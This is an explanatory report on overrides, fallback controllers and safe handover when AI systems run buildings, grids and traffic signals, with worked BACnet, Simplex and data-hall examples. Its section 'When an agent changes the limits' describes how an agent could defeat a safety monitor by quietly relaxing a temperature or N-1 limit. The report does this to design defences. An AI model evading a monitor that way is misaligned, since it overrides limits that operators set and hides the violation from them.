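BACnet has no priority level for AI, so someone has to choose one. For the campus experiments in *Quiver* (2016), which used conventional software, the university's facilities staff gave the researchers one fixed level, and the researchers released their commands afterwards. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on the settings being right, because BACnet ranks commands by priority number and doesn't check whether the sender should be using that number.

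If an installer lets the AI write at level 8, the AI shares a slot with the operator. Chipkin's *BACnet* explains that each new command replaces the slot's previous value. If the AI sent a command every five minutes, as in the Luo trial, an operator's override would last five minutes at most. This would look like an AI resisting correction, although the cause would be one number in a settings file. An addendum that ASHRAE approved in September 2024 adds authentication and authorisation to BACnet, which should let a device reject senders without the right permission. Most equipment installed before then will lack it.

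### One fan, three commands

Suppose an office has a ventilation fan with a default speed of 20 per cent. The AI writes at level 15, the operator at level 8 and the fire alarm at level 2. A dash marks an empty slot.

| Step | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 15 | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody has sent a command | – | – | – | 20% |
| 2. The AI writes 40 | – | – | 40 | 40% |
| 3. The operator writes 70 | – | 70 | 40 | 70% |
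| 4. The AI writes 30 | – | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5. The fire alarm writes 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0% |
| 6. The fire alarm releases | – | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 7. The operator releases | – | – | 30 | 30% |
| 8. The AI releases | – | – | – | 20% |

At step 6 the fan restarts at 70 per cent without a new command, because the operator's earlier command was still in its slot. At step 7 the fan drops to 30 per cent instead of returning to the 40 per cent that the operator overrode. The AI had commanded 30 per cent in the meantime, but that command had no effect until then. An operator should therefore read the lower slots before releasing an override.

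A controller can make this handover smoother. In the hotel system that Ali and colleagues built, the limiter measures each change from the last command the valve carried out, whoever issued it. If an operator leaves a valve at 70 per cent and the AI's policy calls for 30, the AI's next command can go no lower than 60. The system also trains on the command the valve carried out. If it trained on its own ignored commands instead, it could wrongly learn that changing its commands has no effect on the room.

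### Overrides that nobody releases

If the operator goes home after step 3, the fan stays at 70 per cent. The AI, on a five-minute cycle, writes 288 new commands a day, and none of them changes the fan's speed. The override has no built-in expiry, so this can continue for years.

*Visualizing BACnet* (Laird, 2009) explains why staff may not notice an override. Laird was then president of Reliable Controls, a maker of building controllers. An output's status flags don't show that somebody has overridden it, so the workstation has to read the whole priority array and display the result. Many workstations offer a timed override, but the workstation usually has to send the command that ends it. If someone disconnects the workstation before the time is up, that command may never arrive.

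Ordinary use of the screens can also cause the problem. Schneider Electric's *Points are not responding to Plain English program control* (2018) describes a system in which graphics write at level 8 by default and control programs write at level 10. An operator who clicks on a fan to try something can leave a command that blocks the program.

Forgotten overrides can waste energy. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a site where a power cut reset every system and cleared the old overrides. Afterwards the load on the chillers fell by 6 per cent, and weather-adjusted energy use fell by 8 to 25 per cent, depending on the building. These are probably high estimates of the energy the overrides wasted, because utiliVisor sells energy optimisation and the reset may have fixed other problems as well.

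Restarting to clear old commands is also dangerous. Chipkin notes that a restart sets every slot to Null, which would erase an override that was keeping a fan off while a technician worked on it. This is why technicians padlock the power switch instead of relying on a software command.

Better remedies include showing the priority of each command, which the University of Calgary requires in its building graphics. ASHE, an American society of hospital engineers, recommends in *Budget-Friendly Decarbonization* that staff record the reason for every override and its duration. VU Amsterdam's *Lighting Control* describes lights with a permanent override at priority level 8 and a temporary one at level 13, so staff can choose an override that won't outlast its purpose.

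Newer BACnet equipment can store the time of the latest command in each slot (ASHRAE, 2020), so a manager could search for every level 8 command older than a week. The simpler "last command time" can mislead because, when someone releases a higher-priority command and an old one takes over, it shows the time of the release. A three-year-old override can then look a minute old.

### Switches and interlocks on the grid

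Power grids rely more on controlling who may send commands than on ranking them. In a substation, a selector switch near the circuit breaker typically lets the breaker accept commands from the control centre when set to *remote*, and only from the panel beside it when set to *local*. A technician who turns the switch to local blocks commands from the control centre and any AI that works through it. Protective relays normally still open the breaker in either position, because a fault has to be cleared regardless of who controls the breaker.

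Some building equipment has a similar switch. *Priority assignment*, from a chiller manual, explains that the machine follows BACnet commands only when its operating type is set to "network". In the other settings the chiller's own controller decides, and even a level 1 command, the highest priority, has no effect when an operator sends it from a distant workstation. The grid switch has the same weakness. If the technician leaves it in local and drives away, the control centre can't operate the breaker until somebody goes back to change the setting.

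Many grid systems also require two messages to move a switch, a procedure called *select-before-operate*. The first message selects one breaker. The device checks the request, reserves the breaker for that sender and starts a timer. The second message, which must match the first and arrive before the timer runs out, tells the breaker to open or close. IEC 61850 and DNP3, two communication standards that utilities use widely, support this procedure.

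The procedure protects against garbled messages and slips of the hand. A dispatcher who selects the wrong breaker sees it highlighted on the screen and has a moment to cancel. The procedure gives much less protection when an AI is in control, because software can send the select and operate messages within a fraction of a second, and if it has picked the wrong breaker, both messages will go to that breaker. To get an independent check, the utility would have to put a person or a separate program between the two messages, and the check would have to finish before the timer ran out.

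An *interlock* blocks a command when the state of other equipment makes it dangerous. For example, a disconnector is a switch that isolates a line for maintenance but can't safely interrupt a heavy current. Opening it while the circuit breaker is closed can cause an electric arc across the gap, so an interlock keeps the disconnector closed until the breaker has opened. Engineers build interlocks from mechanical keys, wired contacts or software.

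Interlocks apply to the operator as well as the AI, so a blocked override isn't necessarily a malfunction. But they block only the combinations of equipment states that their designers foresaw, and they don't check whether a customer depends on a ventilator.

### The monitor inside the traffic cabinet

The most important override at a road junction works without a person. MARC (2023) describes the *conflict monitor*, a separate device in the roadside cabinet that measures the voltages going to the lights and compares them with a list of movements that may not have a green light together. If two of these movements have a green light together for about half a second, relays disconnect the lights from the signal controller and connect them to a separate flashing device. *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends that after a malfunction the lights flash red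 in every direction, which drivers treat as a stop sign.

The monitor checks only the voltages supplied to the lights, so it works equally well whether the fault lies in a fixed timing plan, a learned controller or a damaged wire. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* mentions that wind or a collision can turn a signal head towards the wrong road, but the monitor would miss this because the voltages would still be correct. It would also accept a plan that made pedestrians wait ten minutes, since the plan would produce no conflicting greens.

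Newer monitors also exchange messages with the controller, according to the U.S. Access Board, a federal agency for accessibility. The monitor can then compare the controller's reports with the actual voltages, but the two devices are less independent. The arrangement is safe only if the monitor can still trigger the flashing when the controller's messages are wrong or stop.

Police officers have their own controls behind a small locked door in the cabinet. The LA DOTD (2025) specification, from Louisiana's transport department, requires four switches. "Manual" lets an officer step through the signal phases with a push button on a cord. "Event flash" makes the controller flash the lights. "Emergency" flashes them through a separate flasher, and "Signal" cuts the power to the lights while the controller keeps running.

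When the controller is working normally, "Event flash" and "Emergency" may look the same from the street. If its software freezes, "Manual" and "Event flash" may do nothing, because both work through the controller, but "Emergency" should still work. The labels don't explain this, so an officer would have to learn it beforehand.

Returning traffic signals to automatic control takes more care than writing Null in a building. The City of Toronto (2017) tells staff to find and repair the fault and record it in the logbook. They then set the police switches to hand control and manual flash, reset the monitor, and step the controller to the amber light for the main road. They return the signals to automatic only when traffic and pedestrians allow, whereas the fan in the trace restarted by itself as soon as the alarm cleared.

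### Emergency stops and exit doors

Machine builders have standard definitions for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sets out three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

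A conveyor belt can usually use a category 0 stop. A heavy machine that brakes with its own motor needs category 1, because it would keep spinning longer without power.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The stop has to override every other function in every operating mode. Resetting the button mustn't restart the machine, so somebody has to give a separate start command.

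A "pause AI" button on a screen doesn't meet this definition. It prevents new commands, but the equipment keeps its power and may keep carrying out its last command. A fan that the AI set to full speed would stay at full speed. The button can still be useful, but staff shouldn't confuse it with the red one. The red one isn't always right for a building either, because "off" isn't always the *safe state*, a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. For example, a fan that is clearing smoke from a staircase should keep running.

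A good override can be simple, as it is on many exit doors. An electromagnetic lock holds a door only while current flows through it. For many doors with these locks, American building codes require a button beside the door that cuts the lock's power independently of the access-control electronics and keeps the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. Many European buildings use a green break-glass box for the same purpose. People can get out even if the access-control software has crashed or a learned system has wrongly classed them as intruders. Cutting the power doesn't release a lock that stays shut without it, so the designer has to choose the lock and the button together.

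### What the override itself depends on

The conflict monitor, the emergency stop and the door button come from different industries, but all follow the principle that an override shouldn't depend on the controller it overrides. An engineer can check this by listing what the two share, such as a power supply, a processor, a network or a password, since a problem with any shared item can disable both at once.

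| Override | What it bypasses | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| BACnet command at level 8 | The AI's command | The network, the device's software and no higher command |
| Local/remote switch | The control centre | Someone at the panel |
| Police push button | The automatic signal timing | The signal controller |
| Emergency flash switch | The signal controller | The flasher, its relays and electricity |
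| Exit button | The access-control system | A lock that opens without power |
| Circuit breaker | Every controller on the circuit | Someone who knows which circuit to switch |

By this test, the hotel system is partly independent. Its limiter has no learned parts, so training can't weaken it, and only a separate program can send commands to the building management system. But all these programs run on one small computer in each building, so a hardware failure could stop the AI and its limiter together. An operator's command should still work, because it goes through the building management system without passing through that computer.

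Ali and colleagues also found that, during testing, the status labels for 78 of the 104 units showed the AI as active when the software was withholding the AI's commands. That error was harmless, but a label showing "shadow" while the AI moves the unit's valve would not be, so staff should check the commands that reach the equipment as well as the label on the screen.

Some AI controllers hand back control by themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the controller in the Luo trial returned the plant to its ordinary program when it found no safe action. This fallback is useful but is not an override, because it relied on the same predictions as the controller's other choices.

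### The German office building

In October 2021, a German engineering firm lost control of an office building's automation system. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), attackers had disabled three-quarters of its several hundred devices and locked the firm out of them. The devices ran the lights, window shutters and motion detectors. They used KNX, a building-automation standard common in Europe, and no AI was involved.

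Every override that went through those devices failed with them. A priority array wouldn't have helped, since it is stored inside the device it controls. The firm asked the device manufacturers for help, but they couldn't unlock the equipment either. The central circuit breakers still worked, and for several weeks staff used them to switch the lights on and off.

The incident supports the principle, because the breakers worked without any of the locked devices. It also shows how little an independent override may be able to do. A breaker can switch a whole lighting circuit, but it can't turn on one lamp when somebody enters a room, or open a motorised shutter, which needs a command as well as power. The arrangement was tolerable in an office, and HSToday reports no other damage. In a hospital, being able to switch only everything on or everything off could be dangerous within an hour.

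The lock was a security feature meant to stop intruders from changing the devices, but once the attackers controlled it, it kept out the people who had built the system. Limes Security, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, eventually recovered the password, and the engineers had the building working again within 30 minutes. Nearly all of the delay came from regaining access. An owner who keeps spare devices, a copy of their settings and a tested way to replace them wouldn't depend on recovering a password.

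### Xcel's locked thermostats

In Germany, attackers took control from the operator. In Colorado, the operator took it from its customers, under a programme that they had joined.

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C), about 22,000 of Xcel Energy's customers couldn't change their own thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that all of them had joined AC Rewards. The programme gave customers a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year in return for letting the utility adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. This was conventional remote control, and nothing in the report suggests that a learned AI system made the decision, but an AI that managed demand could use the same connection.

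Customers could override the utility's setting during earlier events, but not during this one. In BACnet terms, Xcel had moved its command from a slot below the customer's to a slot above it. The equipment was designed to give the utility's command priority in an emergency, and it worked as designed.

Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, said that the programme was voluntary, that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning, and that this was the first such lockout in six years. He said that taking part was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but helped everybody.

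A utility would want the lock because a grid operator can't count on a reduction that customers may cancel at any moment. Assuming each of the 22,000 homes used one kilowatt less on average, they would save 22 megawatts. Assuming a third of the customers then overrode the setting, the utility would lose about 7 of those megawatts, probably in the hottest hour, when it needed them most. The alternative, load shedding, could also have been worse for customers, because it would have switched off their air conditioning completely, along with the fridge and any medical equipment. Denver7's report doesn't show how close Xcel was to that point, so it is hard to judge whether the lockout was necessary.

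Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's home in Arvada, found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). He was used to overriding such messages and told Denver7 he had no idea the utility could lock him out. To him, an emergency meant danger to life or limb. Other customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C). A 79 °F setting alone doesn't explain that, so the air conditioners may have been too weak for the heat, or the utility may have used different settings in different homes.

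Voluntary enrolment is a good answer to the charge that Xcel seized control without permission, but it is less convincing as an answer to Talarico, because customers had learned from six years of working overrides that they had the final say. The person who enrols may also live with others. Lusson (2020), in *Smart Thermostats*, a report for the National Consumer Law Center, notes that some people are at home all day because of age or disability, and that some change the temperature for health reasons. A few hours at 79 °F is a minor nuisance for most healthy adults, but 88 °F could be dangerous for a frail person.

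Residents also lacked an independent override like the one at the German firm, where staff could switch on the lights at the breaker. A household breaker can turn an air conditioner off, but it can't increase the cooling when the thermostat is locked. Most independent overrides work by cutting power, so they are little use to someone who needs the equipment to run.

Xcel could have kept most of the benefit with a different priority order. For example, each thermostat could release the lock automatically if its sensor read 82 °F. If 5 per cent of homes reached that limit and went back to full cooling, the assumed saving would fall only from 22 megawatts to about 21. A frail resident in an overheating flat would get cooling without having to contact the utility.

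The lockout may also have harmed Xcel. Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* describes an angry reaction online, with conservative commentators presenting the event as a preview of life under green energy policies. The programme is voluntary, so if a lockout persuades enough people to leave, the utility will have less demand it can reduce in the next emergency.

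## What runs after the AI is switched off

When an override ends an AI's control, the equipment still needs commands. They may come from a timer, a programmed sequence or a technician at a panel of switches. An operator has to choose this fallback before connecting the AI. The operator also has to plan how to stop the AI, because stopping it can cause harm.

### Four types of stop

Perez distinguishes four types of stop by what makes each one difficult.

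| Type | Perez's example | Main difficulty | A similar case in buildings, grids or traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Somebody has to press the button | An office fan |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | The steps have to happen in a safe order | A chiller whose water pump has to run on after the compressor stops |
| Networked | Railway | Stopping one part changes what is safe elsewhere | A junction that shares a timing plan with its neighbours |
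| Distributed | Agentic AI | Several parts act separately, often under different owners | A cloud agent that instructs thermostats, batteries and contractors |

Washington's escalators have two ways of stopping. An ordinary "glide stop" brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres), while the emergency stop acts immediately and can injure riders.

In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators follow a written sequence of steps to shut the plant down.

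When a traffic engineer takes one junction out of AI control, the queue may spread to the next junction. Railways have a more serious version of this problem, because a stopped train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to go at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver.

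Stopping an AI agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent or the commitments it has made. For example, it might have told a building's thermostats to cool early, promised the utility a cut in demand at 5 p.m. and booked a contractor to shut down a chiller. Somebody has to find and cancel each of these.

Perez points out that the AI model only produces output, which an ordinary program turns into action. An operator can stop that program by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This prevents new commands but doesn't cancel those already sent.

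### The train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in its cab, as the railway's instructions directed.

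No AI was involved in the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster. With no locomotive still running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards the town, about seven miles away. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Switching off the locomotive was a reasonable response to the fire, but it left the train unsafe because a running engine was helping to hold it in place. The failure took time to appear, so the shutdown would have looked successful at first.

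Building managers can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If the computer that runs the AI also forwards temperature alarms, switching off that computer disables the alarms just when staff need them. Before the AI goes live, an operator should list everything else that depends on the computer and arrange a replacement for each item.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* lets an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned AI, run equipment while backed up by a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor checks the equipment and selects which controller's command goes through.

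*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the advanced controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another jet called on the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was conventional automation, and its fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre, which makes it much easier to test than a pilot or a neural network.

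The monitor must act before the equipment breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets every limit now, and *recoverable* if the fallback could take over from there and keep the equipment within its limits from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

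At each check, the process works as follows:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce by the next check.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes to the equipment.
4. If it isn't, the monitor sends the fallback's command instead.
5. The fallback stays in control until the equipment meets a condition for returning to the AI.

Equipment that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because either the AI's command or the fallback's leads to another recoverable state. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, so engineers can change the AI without verifying the fallback again. That helps with systems that retrain daily, like the one in the Luo trial.

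The guarantee still depends on accurate sensors, a correct prediction in step 2, and a working monitor and fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises that the monitor and fallback must both run in every control cycle, and that a crash in the operating system beneath them can remove the protection. Putting the monitor and fallback on the same computer as the AI, as the hotel system does with its limiter, is therefore a weakness.

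Attackers can also disable a fallback without anyone noticing. Perez describes malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it in 2017 only because it shut the plant down by accident. Operators who never test a fallback may not learn that it has failed until they need it.

### The switching rule

For simple equipment, engineers can work out the recoverable region in advance and reduce it to one formula. The AI may stay in control as long as

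V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c

Here x is a column of numbers describing the state of the equipment, such as a position and a speed, and xᵀ is the same list written as a row. P is a square table of weights for each number and each pair of numbers. The product xᵀPx is a single number, V(x), which measures how far the equipment is from its target state. The constant c is the largest value of V at which the AI may stay in control.

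V is a *Lyapunov function*, which means that it falls whenever the fallback is in control and the equipment isn't already at its target. So once V is below c, the fallback keeps it there. The states that satisfy the rule form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if more than two numbers describe the state, and engineers choose c so that the whole shape fits inside the limits.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example that amounts to a cart on a track. Its position x₁ and speed x₂ both have to stay between −1 and 1. The fallback pushes the cart towards the centre and against its direction of motion, with an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. They use c = 1 and

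V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

In this case P has the rows (1.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). Under the fallback, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂². This rate is negative except when the cart is at rest at the centre, so V keeps falling.

| Position | Speed | V | Who controls the cart | What the fallback can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | The AI | Return the cart safely |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.60 | The fallback | Too late, as the cart will cross the position limit |
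| 0.98 | 0 | 1.15 | The fallback | Return the cart safely |

All three states are within the limits. A working monitor would have taken over before the cart reached the second one. In the third, the cart is standing still near the end of the track. The fallback could easily return it, but the rule takes control from the AI anyway. The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states because its shape doesn't match the true region exactly.

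*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that fixed ellipsoids take little computation to check but are too restrictive for nonlinear systems, in which effects aren't proportional to their causes. The alternative is for the monitor to simulate, while the equipment is running, what the fallback would do from the predicted state. The monitor accepts the AI's command only if the simulation stays within the limits. This lets the AI use more of the recoverable region, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that errors grow as the simulation runs further ahead. For a building, whose thermal behaviour changes with doors, people and sunshine, a more restrictive fixed rule may be the better choice.

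### A data hall that overheats in minutes

Suppose the servers in a data hall warm the air by 1 °C a minute when the cooling stops. The fallback cooling takes 3 minutes to start, and the temperature must not exceed 32 °C. The hall warms by 3 °C during those 3 minutes, so control has to switch to the fallback before the temperature passes 29 °C. If it switches at 30 °C, the hall is still within its limit but will reach 33 °C before the fallback starts.

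If the monitor checks only once a minute, switching at 29 °C is too late. The monitor might read 28.9 °C and leave the AI in control, then read 29.9 °C a minute later. The fallback would then start at 32.9 °C. The switching temperature therefore has to be 1 °C lower, because the hall can warm by up to that much between two checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the general method, in which engineers multiply the fastest rate of change by the time between checks and shrink the recoverable region by the result.

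If *r* is the rate of warming, *s* the fallback's starting time and *m* the time between checks, then

switching temperature = limit − *r* × (*s* + *m*) = 32 − 1 × (3 + 1) = 28 °C

| Situation | Calculation | Switch by |
|---|---|---|
| The original hall | 32 − 1 × (3 + 1) | 28 °C |
| A check every 10 seconds | 32 − 1 × (3 + 0.17) | 28.8 °C |
| A fallback that starts in 1 minute | 32 − 1 × (1 + 1) | 30 °C |
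| Servers that heat the hall twice as fast | 32 − 2 × (3 + 1) | 24 °C |

A faster fallback helps more here than a faster monitor. In the last row, a hall that normally runs at 25 °C is already past the switching temperature, so this fallback can't protect it at that load. The operator would have to keep the standby cooling running all the time or limit the servers' workload.

A monitor that predicts the effect of each command could avoid some unnecessary switches to the fallback by leaving the AI in control at 28.5 °C, provided the command keeps the cooling on. But if the chiller then broke down, the next reading would be 29.5 °C and the hall would reach 32.5 °C. The fixed 28 °C rule protects against broken equipment as well as bad commands, as long as the fallback has its own chiller, since better commands won't make a broken chiller work.

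None of these figures includes a safety margin. If the thermometer can read half a degree too low, the original hall needs to switch by 27.5 °C. But if the margin is too large, the fallback will keep taking over when nothing is wrong. During development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have turned it off.

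### Handing over smoothly

Control can pass to the fallback in a second, but an abrupt change in the commands can damage equipment. *Bumpless transfer* means making the new controller's first command match the old controller's last one.

The problem often comes from the fallback's memory. Many ordinary controllers calculate a command by adding a term for the present error to a term that accumulates past errors:

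command = *K* × error + *I*

Suppose the AI holds a cooling valve 60 per cent open while the room is 1 °C too warm. The fallback is running in the background with *K* = 10, and its accumulated term *I* keeps growing because the room stays warm and the fallback's commands have no effect. If *I* has reached 85 when the fallback takes over, the valve will jump to 95 per cent open. To prevent this, the software sets *I* to 50 at the switch. The first command is then 10 + 50 = 60 per cent, and the valve moves gradually from there.

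This works well for a planned handover but can be dangerous in an emergency. If the AI has wrongly shut the valve, a fallback that starts from the AI's last command starts with no cooling. In the data hall, any time the fallback spends opening the valve gradually must count toward its 3-minute starting time. An operator therefore needs a smooth transfer for routine changes and an immediate one when the monitor finds the equipment near its limit.

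Switching back needs a separate rule. If the AI regained control as soon as the hall cooled below 28 °C, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and note that it can wear out actuators. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower temperature for the return. For example, the system could switch to the fallback at 28 °C and back to the AI at 25 °C. Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' commands as the equipment approaches the switching point.

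A third remedy is to keep the fallback running for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses it to let a system settle before the advanced controller takes over again. The Luo team left a two-hour gap after each handover, which suggests that a cooling plant may need a dwell time of hours rather than minutes.

If a faulty sensor caused the AI's bad command, the AI may send the same command again when it regains control, because waiting doesn't fix the fault. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a latched design, in which the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a person's approval. This suits most buildings, where an extra night of ordinary control wastes only some energy. The F-16 system returns control once the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, because an aircraft in flight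 can't wait for an engineer.

### The AI cooling trials

Google's data centres are an early example of direct AI control with a fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that only recommended settings and a 2018 version that controlled the cooling directly under staff supervision. Staff could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then controlled the cooling.

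According to ITWeb, the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Its neural networks then chose efficient actions within safety limits, much as in the later Luo trial, and the data centre's own control system checked the actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times reports that the system had eight safety mechanisms.

MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* reports that the autonomous system's measured improvement grew from 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent over nine months. The earlier advisory system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The two results may not share a baseline, so they don't show that the advisory system worked better than the autonomous one.

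Sources disagree about whether this AI used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as confirmed, because a predictive controller could also fit the public description. Luo and colleagues write that their own reinforcement-learning algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is good evidence because their team included Google staff. Either way, the predictions came from neural networks, so a learned system was in control.

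In the later trial in commercial buildings, the AI cut energy use by about 9 per cent at the university campus and 13 per cent at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller before the trial began, which made it harder to beat. But both tests took place as the weather was turning cooler. At the site with a published breakdown, savings were largest when it was cool and demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines were already running near full capacity, which left the AI less to improve. An operator who switches to the fallback during a heatwave may therefore lose relatively little in energy savings, and a heatwave is also when there would be the least time to correct a bad command.

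For the trial, engineers modified the building management system so that it could switch safely between its normal program and the AI's settings. The two alternated daily, so each site had dozens of handovers. These handovers are useful evidence that the fallback worked in routine use, but because they were scheduled, they show little about taking over from an AI that has already pushed the plant close to a limit.

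The arrangement was also weaker than a Simplex architecture because the AI's own networks checked its actions. The building management system's safety checks were more independent, but Luo and colleagues don't describe a verified set of states from which the ordinary controller could always recover.

Trane has since sold AI control as a commercial service, but the main published result is still energy savings, which don't show how often a fallback takes over or how well it performs. An operator judging safety would learn more from a record of unplanned handovers than from another savings figure.

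### Government guidance on returning to non-AI control

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance includes advice on fallbacks for AI in the computers and networks that run physical equipment in power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure. The partners came from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

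It advises operators to maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup. For a data hall, a known good state might include a copy of the controller settings saved on a day when everything worked. This differs from a safe state of the equipment, because restoring the saved settings won't cool a hall that is already at 31 °C.

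CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example if the AI's output falls below safety or performance requirements. Staff can discuss a performance problem, such as the AI using more energy than the old program, at the next weekly meeting, but the switch has to be automatic when a safety threshold is crossed, such as the hall reaching 28 °C. The guidance doesn't provide a formula for choosing a threshold, so each operator has to do a calculation like the one for the data hall, using the equipment's real starting times.

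Other recommendations deal with how the switch would happen:

- The AI should have a failsafe that returns its work to traditional automation or manual control.
- Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Contracts should specify when the operator can disable AI features in a vendor's product.
- Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other sensors, including their own senses.

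Even a fallback that works perfectly is of little use if the contract lets only the vendor activate it and the vendor's office is closed.

CISA advises operators to limit active AI control without a person involved, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. In the data hall, a person has only a few minutes to act, so their useful work is to choose the threshold and test the fallback beforehand.

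A company could follow all of this advice and still leave its customers without a service for hours. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service when an AI system stops. For example, a hospital would still have to triage patients, and a water company would still have to supply water. This is a more useful target than a general instruction to have a backup, because staff can disconnect the AI and test whether they can meet it.

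### When an agent changes the limits

The monitor in the data hall works because the limit stays at 32 °C. Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI agent could defeat this kind of monitor without breaking any rule it checks.

A reinforcement-learning controller can't change its own limits, because engineers write them, but an agent may write the planning problem that contains its limits. Suppose its goal is to finish a large computing job on a hot day, and no plan can do so while keeping the hall below 32 °C. The agent raises the limit in the problem to 35 °C and finds a plan. If the monitor takes its limit from the same problem, it recalculates the temperature for switching to the fallback as 35 − 4 = 31 °C. The hall can then reach 35 °C before the fallback cools it, and the monitor will record no violation.

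Zhang and colleagues describe this as using authority nobody granted. In a power grid, the agent might relax a limit that only another department or company is allowed to change.

Engineers can protect a Simplex monitor against the data-hall version of the objection by storing the 32 °C limit in the monitor, where the agent can't change it, and measuring the temperature with a separate sensor. Control would then switch at 28 °C whatever the agent wrote in its own problem. The objection therefore applies only to monitors that share their limits with the agent.

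Limits that no sensor can measure are harder to protect. Grid operators follow the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. An agent that relaxes this rule may produce a cheaper plan in which every line carries a normal load, but the remaining lines couldn't carry the extra load if one failed. A monitor that checks only the present state of the grid would not switch to the fallback before a line failed.

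Zhang and colleagues would therefore check the problem before the agent solves it. Engineers would define which kinds of problem the agent may pose and which limits it may relax, and a separate safety layer would reject anything else. The safety layer would also need to check each step of the plan, because a series of switching operations can put the grid in an unsafe condition partway through and still end with it in a safe one.

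Forbidding all changes to the limits would be simpler but often impractical. In the Luo trial, the limits on the AI's actions sometimes conflicted so that no action was allowed, and engineers and the building's manager had to work out which limits were necessary. A grid operator may also have good reasons to accept a small, temporary overload to avoid disconnecting customers. In both cases, a person with the right authority makes the change, and everyone else can find out about it.

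A utility could test this prediction on a simulator by giving an agent an unsolvable problem and checking whether the monitor detects the limit the agent changes.

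## Undoing an effect that has already occurred

A fallback controller only determines what the equipment does next. After it takes over, a room the AI overheated is still hot, and customers the AI disconnected still have no power. Somebody has to undo those effects, and the methods used to undo changes in software often fail on physical ones.

The usual way to undo a change in software is *rollback*, which restores a saved copy of an earlier state. If an AI writes wrong setpoints into a building management system, the manager can restore the correct values by loading the previous night's settings.

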